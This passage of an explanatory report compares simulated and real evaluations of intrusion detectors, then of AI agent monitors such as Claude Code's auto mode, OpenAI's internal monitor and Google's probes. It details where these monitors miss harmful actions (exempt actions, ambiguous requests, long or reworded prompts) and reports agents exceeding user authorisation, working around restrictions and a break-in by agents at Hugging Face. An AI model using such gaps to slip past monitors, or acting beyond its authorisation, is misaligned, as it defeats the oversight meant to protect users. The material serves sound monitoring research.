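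Real networks also carry a lot of malformed traffic that network engineers call "crud". Badly written software sends broken packets (the small units in which networks carry data), and sometimes storms of packets that look just like a deliberate flood. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included such traffic, although it is the harmless traffic most likely to cause false alarms.

The simulated base also had little traffic. On the four days McHugh checked, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 500 in a university building with roughly 100 workstations. If false alarms increase in proportion to traffic, a detector that produced ten a day at 40 kilobits per second would produce about 125 a day in that building. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledged that some large sites had much more traffic but said the simulated volume was representative of the Air Force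 in 1998.

McHugh also criticised the mix of attacks. Probes, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses, were by far the most common hostile activity in practice but made up only about a fifth of the simulated attacks. A detector that catches 90% of probes and 30% of other attacks would catch 42% of attacks in the simulated mix, but 84% at a site where nine in ten attacks are probes. A single detection rate for all attacks therefore predicts little unless the mix is realistic.

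Most of the attacks in the 1998 test hit just three machines, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the rest of the network. McHugh accused nobody of doing this, but thought the rules permitted it. More generally, the scoring favoured detectors that developers could tune to a known mix of attacks and harmless traffic. To transfer that tuning to a real site, developers would have to show that the simulated mix was accurate or obtain real training data from every site. McHugh argued that they had not shown the mix was accurate and might not be able to obtain the data.

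### A detector that should not have worked

Mahoney and Chan suspected that some detectors were succeeding for the wrong reasons, so they built one that they said "could not possibly work". It reads a single byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the first packet of each incoming connection. During training it records which values occur. During the test it raises an alarm at any new value, unless another new value appeared within the past minute.

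The version that read only the third byte of the sender's address caught 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. This was about as good as the best systems in the official evaluation. Mahoney and Chan then added an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server to both the training and the test data, and this version caught nothing. The table shows what happened to it and to four others:

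| Byte examined | Attacks caught, simulated traffic | False alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks caught, mixed traffic | False alarms, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Connection options, fourth byte | 15 | 2 | 0 | 255 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

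The last row shows that a false alarm rate can change greatly between tests even when the miss rate doesn't. The detector caught four attacks in each test, but its false alarms rose from none to about 200 a day.

The clearest artefact is in the time-to-live field, a number in every internet packet. Each router reduces it by one so that a lost packet eventually expires. In the simulation, packets from seven unrelated attacks had values of 253 or 126, which were absent from the harmless training traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this happened because the team generated attacks and harmless traffic on different physical machines, even when both carried the same source address. A detector could therefore recognise an attack by the machine that had produced it. The simulated traffic contained only 9 different time-to-live values, compared with 177 in the real traffic, where 253 and 126 would not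 have stood out.

Separate test data didn't expose the problem. Mahoney and Chan selected promising bytes using the first two weeks of traffic and tested them on the other three, and nearly all did well again. The same simulation had produced all five weeks, so the quirks that made an attack easy to spot in the first two weeks also did so in the other three.

Some artefacts arose because the simulated harmless traffic varied less than real traffic. In the simulation, only two attacks opened mail connections without the standard greeting. About 3% of real mail connections also omitted it, so a rule requiring the greeting would have caused frequent false alarms. Neither attack depended on omitting the greeting, so an attacker could also have evaded the rule by including it.

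Other artefacts came from badly simulated attacks. In a "smurf" attack, the attacker tricks many computers into flooding a victim with replies. The fictional base's simple network couldn't carry out this attack directly, and the packets that imitated it failed the usual check for transmission errors. A detector could find the imitation by looking for failed checks, but the packets in a real attack come from working computers and would pass.

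### Why unfamiliar traffic is a poor sign of attack

Mahoney and Chan studied anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. These detectors need normal traffic to become predictable after enough training, and the simulated traffic did. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in it, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. The real server had 24,924 such addresses, and 53% of them appeared only in the second half of the data. About 13,200 addresses would therefore have been new to a detector trained on the first half, and presumably nearly all of them were harmless. More training would not have solved the problem, because new addresses kept arriving at a steady rate.

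Too little variety also changes the scores themselves. Mahoney and Chan had built several detectors that score a new value as

score = t × n / r,

where t is the time since the last new value, n is the number of training examples, and r is the number of different values seen in training. With t and n unchanged, a new time-to-live value would score about 20 times higher after training on the simulated traffic, where r is 9, than after training on the real traffic, where r is 177. A developer who retrained the detector on real traffic but kept the old threshold could miss many attacks. Without retraining, the detector would raise false alarms on the many harmless values that the simulation had left out.

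Some kinds of network event are also hard to calibrate for because they come in bursts of every length. Mahoney and Chan note that this makes their average rate difficult to measure, however long the sample. Even a week of real traffic can therefore give a misleading false alarm rate.

### What happened when real traffic was added

Despite these problems, Mahoney and Chan proposed keeping the simulated attacks in the DARPA data and adding real harmless traffic. They thought that simulating harmless internet traffic accurately was impractical, but that most of the attacks were realistic because the Lincoln team had run published attack code.

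Their argument for this is simple. Suppose a field takes r_S different values in the simulated traffic and r_R in the real traffic. The number of different values in the mixture, r_M, must satisfy

max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R.

For senders' addresses, r_S is 29 and r_R is 24,924, so the mixture contains about as many values as the real traffic, and the artificial regularity disappears. The method fails for destination addresses because the simulation had 16 destinations but the real traffic came from a single server, so r_M is 16 or 17 and any artefact remains.

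Mixing can also introduce a new artefact if a detector learns to recognise the real traffic and treats it separately. Mahoney and Chan changed some of their detectors so that no rule depended only on simulated data. For one detector, they also replaced the real traffic's destination address with that of one of the four simulated victims, chosen at random.

They then tested each detector at a threshold that gave 100 false alarms, and judged whether the feature behind each detection had any plausible connection with the attack. A forged sender's address is a plausible sign of an attack that forges addresses. An unfamiliar address is not a plausible sign of an attack on a public web server, which gets new visitors all the time. These are the results for four detectors they had built themselves:

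| Detector | Plausible detections, simulated traffic | All detections, simulated traffic | Plausible detections, mixed traffic | All detections, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 31 | 51 | 19 | 23 |
| ALAD | 16 | 47 | 10 | 12 |
| LERAD | 49 | 87 | 25 | 30 |
| NETAD | 61 | 128 | 27 | 41 |

When real traffic was mixed into the simulation, NETAD's miss rate rose from 28% to 77% of the 177 attacks. Across the four detectors, implausible detections fell from 156 to 25, as expected if mixing removed the artefacts, but plausible detections also fell, from 157 to 81. Real traffic is less predictable, so a detector has fewer reliable rules and needs a higher threshold to stay within the same number of false alarms. LERAD, for example, discards any rule that raises an alarm during the last tenth of its training data. It lost 10–20% of its rules on simulated traffic and 50% on mixed traffic.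 Deleting the artefacts from the simulation would therefore still have left the miss rate too low.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The real traffic came from one server, three years after the simulation, and Mahoney and Chan call their plausibility test somewhat subjective. They also found 33 suspicious web requests in the supposedly harmless traffic. Attacks in the training data can teach a detector to accept similar ones, so cleaner data might have led to more detections.

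There is much stronger evidence that the artefacts exist. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, used a different tool and also found that damaged and unusual packets were missing. They noted that researchers were still using the data widely ten years after the test.

### Errors in a newer benchmark

Researchers built later benchmarks to avoid these weaknesses. CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is one of the most popular. Its harmless traffic comes from programs trained on records of people's network use, and its attacks include password guessing, website attacks and botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. The dataset summarises the traffic as more than 2.8 million "flows", each meant to represent one connection.

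In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen used the raw traffic to check how the institute had produced these flows. They found errors at almost every stage.

To close a connection, each computer sends a packet signalling that it has finished. The institute's software ended a flow at the first of these packets and recorded any later packets as a new flow. These extra flows usually consisted of two nearly empty packets, but they received the same label as the original connection. They made up 25.9% of the dataset.

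The labels were also unreliable, because the institute labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between the attacker's and victim's machines during the scheduled attack, without checking its contents. Many of these flows carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet traffic, about two in three connection attempts were rejected. When Engelen and colleagues corrected the flows and removed empty ones from the attack classes, the number of flows from password-guessing attacks on websites fell from 1,507 to 151, and the number of botnet flows fell from 1,956 to 738.

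One of the simulated attacks, DoS Hulk, didn't work at all. This tool for overloading web servers is supposed to hold connections open, but the version used in the simulation sent the server requests to close them. DoS Hulk accounted for about 41% of the flows labelled as attacks in the original data.

Overall accuracy did not reveal these problems. Engelen and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the original data, on a version with the flows repaired, and on a version with the labels corrected too. Accuracy was 99% each time. Botnet flows make up less than 0.1% of the original data, so a detector can miss all of them without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. The classifier missed 55% of them with the original data and 1% with the fully corrected data. The one trained on the original data had learned to recognise botnets by the packets that reject a connection, so it was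 detecting failed connections rather than botnet activity.

Correcting relatively few labels made most of the difference. The botnet miss rate was 60% just before the last correction, which changed about 9,100 of some 2.27 million labels (0.4%), judging by the number of flows in each class.

A detector's score can also stay the same while the features it relies on change. For an attack that sends web requests in slow fragments, the corrections removed almost 70% of the flows but did not affect performance. Engelen and colleagues found, however, that the classifier had begun to use the time between packets, which is how a human analyst would recognise the attack.

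The near-perfect scores on the corrected data show only that the labels now agree better with the traffic. They don't show that the detector would work on another network, because the training and test flows came from one simulation. Engelen and colleagues also found errors in how the institute built the flows in the dataset's 2018 successor. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reports that many newer datasets remain largely unanalysed, so they may well contain similar errors.

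Overestimated performance is a problem throughout security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) identifies ten common pitfalls that can make a system look better than it is. One of them, sampling bias, was present in 60% of the papers reviewed, meaning their data didn't represent the real problem well enough. The paper ends by repeating Sommer and Paxson's call from a decade earlier for researchers to look beyond the "closed world" and study machine learning in working security systems.

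### Training on one network and testing on another

A simple way to estimate how well a detector will transfer is to train it on one dataset and test it on another. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) did this with two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. The best method, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it was 95.08% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% accurate on TON_IoT. Its accuracy fell sharply when it was tested on the other dataset.

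This result agrees with earlier work. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) cites research in which simple models had near-perfect scores on their own dataset and did considerably worse on others. Those models were trained on labelled attacks, but *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes a study by D'Hooge and colleagues that found a substantial average drop for unsupervised detectors, which learn without labels, too.

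A developer can't work out from a fall in accuracy alone how to correct the threshold, because the harmless traffic, the attacks and the share of attacks can all differ between two datasets.

Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, separated these effects by changing only the attacks. They trained detectors on one network's traffic, then tested them on the same network's harmless traffic combined with attacks from other networks. The false positive rate couldn't change, because the detectors and the harmless test traffic stayed the same, but the detectors missed most of the unfamiliar attacks.

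However, some detectors worked surprisingly well on attacks from other networks. One, trained on TON_IoT data that included no botnets, had an F1 score of 82% on botnets from other networks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks caught, so the detector caught at least 69% of them. Another detector, trained on a dataset of flooding attacks, worked very well on other networks' flooding attacks, even though those attacks used different methods.

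These successes may partly be another artefact, because an attack recorded on a different network also carries traces of that network's equipment and settings, and a detector could have responded to those instead of the attack. The test also can't show how many false alarms the detectors would raise elsewhere. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* makes the related point that testing with familiar harmless traffic differs from moving to a completely new dataset.

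One possible remedy is to remove features that identify a particular network. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* mentions recent work that dropped internet addresses and port numbers so that a detector would have to rely on behaviour. That prevents the most obvious shortcuts, but it would not have removed the time-to-live and window-size artefacts in the DARPA data, which were in other fields.

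### Where simulation gave useful answers

Missed attacks in a simulation can be more informative than detected ones, because artefacts usually make attacks easier to find. An attack that a detector misses anyway is probably hard for it. In the 1999 DARPA test, all 18 detectors missed the same ten of the 58 attack types. Lippmann and colleagues traced misses to causes that didn't depend on how realistic the harmless traffic was. Some detectors never examined the network service under attack, or didn't examine it closely enough. Others used descriptions of old attacks that didn't match new ones, or had no activity logs from the affected computer. A developer could fix these problems without knowing the false alarm rate at a real site.

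The 1998 evaluation also revealed a general weakness in the detectors, which were poor at recognising new attacks. The Lincoln team designed the 1999 evaluation mainly to measure this ability, and the detectors still performed poorly. More realistic traffic would probably not reverse this conclusion, since the simulation had made many attacks too easy to spot.

Results held up better for features that the simulation had reproduced reasonably well. Mahoney and Chan tested SPADE, a detector that looks for rare combinations of addresses and ports. With 200 false alarms allowed, its default version, which ignores the sender's address, caught eight attacks in simulated traffic and between seven and nine in three different mixtures with real traffic. A version that also used the sender's address caught six in simulated traffic but only one or two in the mixtures. The numbers are small, but they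 suggest that an unrealistic simulation doesn't invalidate every result. Mahoney and Chan also thought the artefacts might matter little for detectors that search for known attack patterns, because such detectors don't depend on a model of normal traffic.

Simulated benchmarks may not compare detectors fairly, though researchers often defend them for that purpose even if the absolute error rates are wrong. McHugh quotes an early researcher in wordspotting, the detection of chosen words in recorded speech, who found that comparisons between techniques changed when the test recordings changed. The results became stable only after the researchers had greatly enlarged their collection. In Mahoney and Chan's table, the four detectors rank in the same order by total detections in simulated and mixed traffic, but four detectors are too few to settle the question.

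### Which lessons apply to agent traces

Developers can easily copy the deliberately inadequate detector. Before trusting a monitor's results on synthetic traces, they can test a classifier that is given only an irrelevant feature, such as the length of a trace, the format of its dates or the names of its files. If that classifier separates harmful traces from harmless ones, the monitor may be using the same clue. The test should cover each kind of harm separately, since the botnet errors in CICIDS2017 did not visibly affect the total.

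A developer with some proxy traffic can also count the different commands, websites and file types that appear as the number of traces grows, then do the same for the synthetic traces. If the count levels off in the synthetic traces but keeps rising in the proxy traces, the synthetic traces are too uniform, and the false positive rate measured on them is probably too low.

Running agents in a real sandbox doesn't guarantee enough variety. The Lincoln team simulated the users but let real operating systems handle the low-level details of each connection, so most individual packets were genuine. Those details were still unrealistically regular, because only a few machines had produced the traffic. Commands in an agent sandbox also produce genuine output, but hundreds of runs in one environment may share the same folder structure, software versions and invented colleagues.

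Labels need the same care as traces. Engelen and colleagues gave failed attacks a separate "attempted" label to distinguish what an attacker intended from what happened. The same label would suit the sandbox runs that Storf and colleagues excluded because the agent hadn't completed its side task. Researchers could then study those runs without counting each one as a miss.

Other lessons depend on how network detectors work. An anomaly detector learns only from its training traffic, so it can turn any accident in that traffic into a rule. A language model that monitors agents from written instructions is less exposed to shortcuts of the time-to-live kind, because it already has a broad idea of what theft or sabotage looks like and doesn't learn a new rule from each synthetic trace. Monitors retrained on synthetic traces, and probes that read a model's internal activations, are more exposed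 because they learn from the examples. A developer who keeps revising a prompt against the same traces can also fit it to their quirks, as Storf and colleagues found.

Unfamiliar behaviour should also cause less trouble for a monitor that can read the user's request. A network detector usually can't determine why a new address has connected, but an agent monitor with access to the request can check whether an unusual command serves it. That check can still be wrong, and not every monitor has access to the request.

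The biggest difference is that network researchers could run the same code that real attackers used, which is why Mahoney and Chan were willing to combine simulated attacks with real harmless traffic. There is no equivalent code for an agent that exceeds its authority without being told to. An agent developer who followed Mahoney and Chan's method would therefore get a better estimate of the false positive rate, but would still have to estimate the miss rate from staged misbehaviour.

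## How agent monitors performed on simulated and real actions

Testing a monitor on simulated and real examples of the same behaviour, with the same threshold, is the clearest way to find out how well simulation predicts its real error rates. Published tests of agent monitors rarely allow this comparison. The fullest results are for auto mode, the monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

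### How auto mode decides

Auto mode runs file reads and searches without checking them, because they change nothing. It also runs a second group of routine actions unchecked, because Anthropic considers them easy to review afterwards. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which at launch ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the tool outputs, which may contain an attacker's instructions. In tests, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions when Anthropic left the explanations and outputs in. A version that read only the tool calls had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

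Both stages of the classifier read the same text, apart from the final instruction. In the first stage, that instruction tells the model to err towards blocking and to answer with a single yes or no. If the answer is to block, the second stage has the model reason in writing before it decides. Neither stage produces a score, so nobody can compute a threshold from a calibration set. Instead, the wording of the final instruction controls how readily each stage blocks, and finding out how a new wording affects the error rates requires running the tests again.

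More than twenty default rules define what the classifier blocks, such as destroying data, weakening security or skipping a review. By default, it treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, but users can add their company's own servers and storage. The same classifier can therefore have different error rates at different companies. For example, it may raise false alarms about ordinary uploads if a company hasn't listed its storage as trusted.

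### Anthropic's three test sets

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive information to an outside destination.

| | Harmless real actions flagged | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

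The second stage reverses about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also reverses about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions and 4% of those on leaks.

The 17% miss rate is about 9 misses in 52. Its exact 95% confidence interval is 8% to 30%, slightly wider than the approximate interval given earlier. If the true miss rate were 8%, there would be about a 2.5% chance of nine or more misses, and if it were 30%, about the same chance of nine or fewer. For the 57 misses among 1,000 synthetic leaks, the interval is 4% to 7%.

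The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two sets contain different behaviours, so the difference doesn't measure how much simulation overstates the monitor's performance. Sending a password to an unknown server is wrong under almost any instructions, but deleting a code branch is overeager only if the user didn't ask for it, so the classifier has to work out what the user authorised. Anthropic would need synthetic overeager actions or real leaks to isolate the effect of simulation.

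The 17% is probably too low because of how Anthropic collected the 52 actions. Either an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to catch. Anthropic also used this set during development to tune the first stage and decide what the classifier should read, so new actions would probably give a somewhat higher rate.

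The 6.6% figure can't be a simple count, since 6.6% of 52 actions is about 3.4. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same action.

Usage at Gusto, a business software company, provides one rough check on the false positive rate from outside Anthropic. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one blocked action. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would have a 10% chance of a false alarm after about 26 checked actions, if errors were independent. Gusto's figure therefore fits the 0.4% if its sessions are about that long and most of the blocks were mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report the session length or the share of blocks that were mistakes. The second condition is plausible, because about one checked action in 200 would have to be harmful for even half of the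 blocks to be correct at these error rates.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave it unclear how far the agent may go. They wrote 128 requests covering four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. In one of the vaguest, the user says only that a stale job could use attention. A fixed rule determined which items each request authorised.

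Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%), and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false positive rate of 19.8%.

Both rates depend on which actions count. Auto mode's design exempted 93 of the 253 from checking:

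| Actions counted | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 exempt actions | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Auto mode always allows exempt actions, so they can add misses but not false positives. Leaving them out of the calculation lowers the miss rate and raises the false positive rate without changing any decisions. The 81% miss rate reflects the protection users get from the whole system, and the 70% miss rate is for the classifier alone.

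Ji and colleagues excluded actions that only read data. If they had counted 1,000 of those, all harmless and all allowed, the false positive rate would have fallen from 19.8% to 2%. Retries raised the false positive rate in the service-restart tasks. After a refusal, the agent often tried the same commands again one at a time, and each new refusal counted as another false alarm.

Results also depended on the task. Auto mode missed 93% of the harmful actions in the file-deletion tasks and 53% in the job-cancellation tasks. File deletion accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without those tasks the overall miss rate would have been 64%. The miss rate was 88% for requests concerning low-impact systems and 75% for high-impact ones, while the false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. Lowering a threshold would have a similar effect, so the classifier seems to become more cautious when more is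 at stake.

A language model, Claude Opus, judged whether each action stayed within the authorised items. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculated that changing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. If people disputed all 253 labels at the same rate, 12%, about 30 would be in doubt. Even if 30 of the misses were really harmless actions, the miss rate would still be 76%.

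Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 81% with Anthropic's 17%. They built their tasks so that forbidden items closely resembled permitted ones, whereas Anthropic's examples came from ordinary work. Their test shows that the classifier is much less accurate near the limits of what a user has authorised, but it doesn't measure how often real users' requests lead an agent close to those limits.

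### Tests that count harmful outcomes

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how often a task ended in harm. This isn't a miss rate, because an agent may never attempt anything harmful, and a blocked agent may cause the harm in another way. On 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of coding requests that can easily lead to harm, 14.8% of runs ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 tasks that Wu and colleagues designed to make the harm hard to see, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. Each of these tasks had a harmless twin, and auto mode blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of the twins.

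These results don't describe the product that Anthropic's customers use, because Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and used Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The runs without approval used different agent software, which could account for part of the gap.

In a cleaner comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with their own monitor but kept the agent, its software and the classifier's language model the same. Their monitor first runs each command in an isolated environment, where it can undo the changes, and then reads a report of what the command did. Harm fell to 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on the concealed tasks.

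In another experiment on the concealed tasks, one model received the full conversation, with and without this report. The report lowered the rate of harm from 17.6% to 7.8% and the share of twins blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%. Better evidence thus reduced both errors, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

### The case for making auto mode the default

Anthropic published three more comparisons in August 2026 when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The first came from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, whose method of planting attacks in real coding traces appeared earlier. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic never saw. Across both sets,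 the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the unseen attacks is the more informative one, because Anthropic could not have fitted the classifier to them. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on the unseen set was also 12%, the new one would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%.

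The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general kind. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It also gave no false positive rate for the strengthened classifier. A classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more of everything, so without that rate readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing attacks from harmless behavior more accurately.

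The second comparison used the experiment with 1,053 paid testers described earlier. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous requests, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

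Testers' refusals would have added little to auto mode's protection. Testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, a lower rate than their average across all commands.

The researchers planted obviously dangerous commands, so the miss rate may be higher than 11% for the subtler mistakes an agent makes in real work. The experiment also didn't measure how often auto mode would have blocked the harmless requests in the same sessions, so it compares misses but not false alarms.

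For the third comparison, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

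This is the only one of the three results that concerns actual harm to users, but it gives harm as a share of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common under both. Anthropic doesn't say how often they flagged either mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. That would make auto mode look safer than it is.

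Anthropic evaluated its own product in all three comparisons and published the results to support a decision about that product. Apollo's unseen attacks make the evidence somewhat more independent, although Anthropic reported that result too. Anthropic has also published figures unfavorable to auto mode, including the 17%, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

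### How widely one monitor's miss rate can vary

Across these tests, auto mode's miss rate ranged from under 6% to 81%:

| Kind of harmful action | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's planted attacks, after strengthening | Not published | 7% |
| Plainly dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
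| Ambiguous requests, checked actions only | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between March and August, which may explain some of the variation, but most of it probably comes from the tests. The staged tests gave both the lowest and the highest miss rates, with the real actions in between, so developers have no standard correction to apply to a simulated miss rate.

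The miss rate in use depends on how common each kind of harmful action is. If nine in ten harmful actions resembled the 52 real examples and the rest resembled Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, auto mode would miss about 23%. With an even split, it would miss 49%. None of the tests measured the real mix. McHugh found the same gap in the simulated attacks on the fictional air base.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI and Anthropic

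In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews the coding agents its staff use. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read 99.9% of internal coding traffic, including the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI had found agents working around restrictions to finish their tasks, but no sabotage or scheming.

A finding of no sabotage is hard to interpret without a miss rate, and OpenAI couldn't measure one on this traffic because nobody knew how many harmful traces it contained. The nearest substitute was a comparison with employees' reports. The monitor flagged every case employees had reported independently, and others they hadn't reported.

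GovAI objects that comparing a monitor's flags with employees' reports is weak evidence of its miss rate if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, employees report the 20 most obvious cases, and the monitor flags those 20 and 30 others. The monitor has caught every case the employees reported but missed half of the misbehaviour. The comparison gives a fair estimate of the miss rate only if employees are as likely to report cases that are hard for the monitor to detect as easy ones.

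Reading a random sample of unflagged traces would avoid this bias, but it takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If one unflagged trace in 10,000 contains harm, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful trace.

Both companies therefore also test their internal monitors with synthetic attacks. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these attacks, but GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. (These monitors are separate from auto mode, which blocks actions instead of sending transcripts for review.) The share of attacks that the company ends up catching is

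share of traffic monitored × share of attacks flagged × share of those that reach a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer escalates.

If the four shares were 95%, 90%, 80% and 70%, the company would catch 48% of attacks, even though its monitor flagged 90% of the attacks it checked. The result would be lower if attacks were more common in unmonitored traffic than in monitored traffic. GovAI asks companies to publish the inputs to this calculation: the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

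### Probes that did equally well until the prompts grew longer

Google's probes for cyberattack requests read users' prompts, not agents' actions. But Kramár and colleagues measured something that the tests of auto mode did not. They set each probe's threshold on one kind of data and then reported its error rates on several others. These are the results for four of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to do the same job:

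| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Maximum-score probe | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
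| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

An attention probe learns which parts of a prompt to weight most. The rolling-window probe does this within short stretches of text and keeps the highest result. The maximum-score probe combines the highest scores from anywhere in the prompt, so a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a high score.

On short prompts, all five classifiers missed between 8.6% and 10.0% of attacks and flagged about 1% or less of ordinary prompts. A developer who tested only on short prompts would have had little reason to prefer one over another. On long prompts, the first attention probe missed 88% of attacks and the maximum-score probe flagged 82% of harmless prompts, which made both nearly useless.

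The attention probe's failure would also have been hard to spot after launch. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so nobody would have complained about false alarms. The maximum-score probe's problem would have been obvious within hours.

Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well on long prompts after training only on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests because it did significantly better overall than the baseline probes. A variant had a lower overall error, but with much wider error bars. No classifier was good at detecting attacks that a language model had reworded, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than a fifth of them.

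The long prompts were partly artificial too. Kramár and colleagues built them by combining short requests with public code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Real users' prompts of that length might give different error rates. Still, the maximum-score probe's false positive rate rose more than seventyfold, which is a reason for caution about using thresholds set on other data. By comparison, when Cunningham and colleagues moved their chat classifiers from public logs to production, refusal rates stayed within a factor of three of the rate they had set.

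### False alarms from AI auditors

A monitor can also audit a large archive of transcripts after an incident. In 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, used language models this way to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, and the analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. METR warned that its auditing models might have made errors it hadn't caught.

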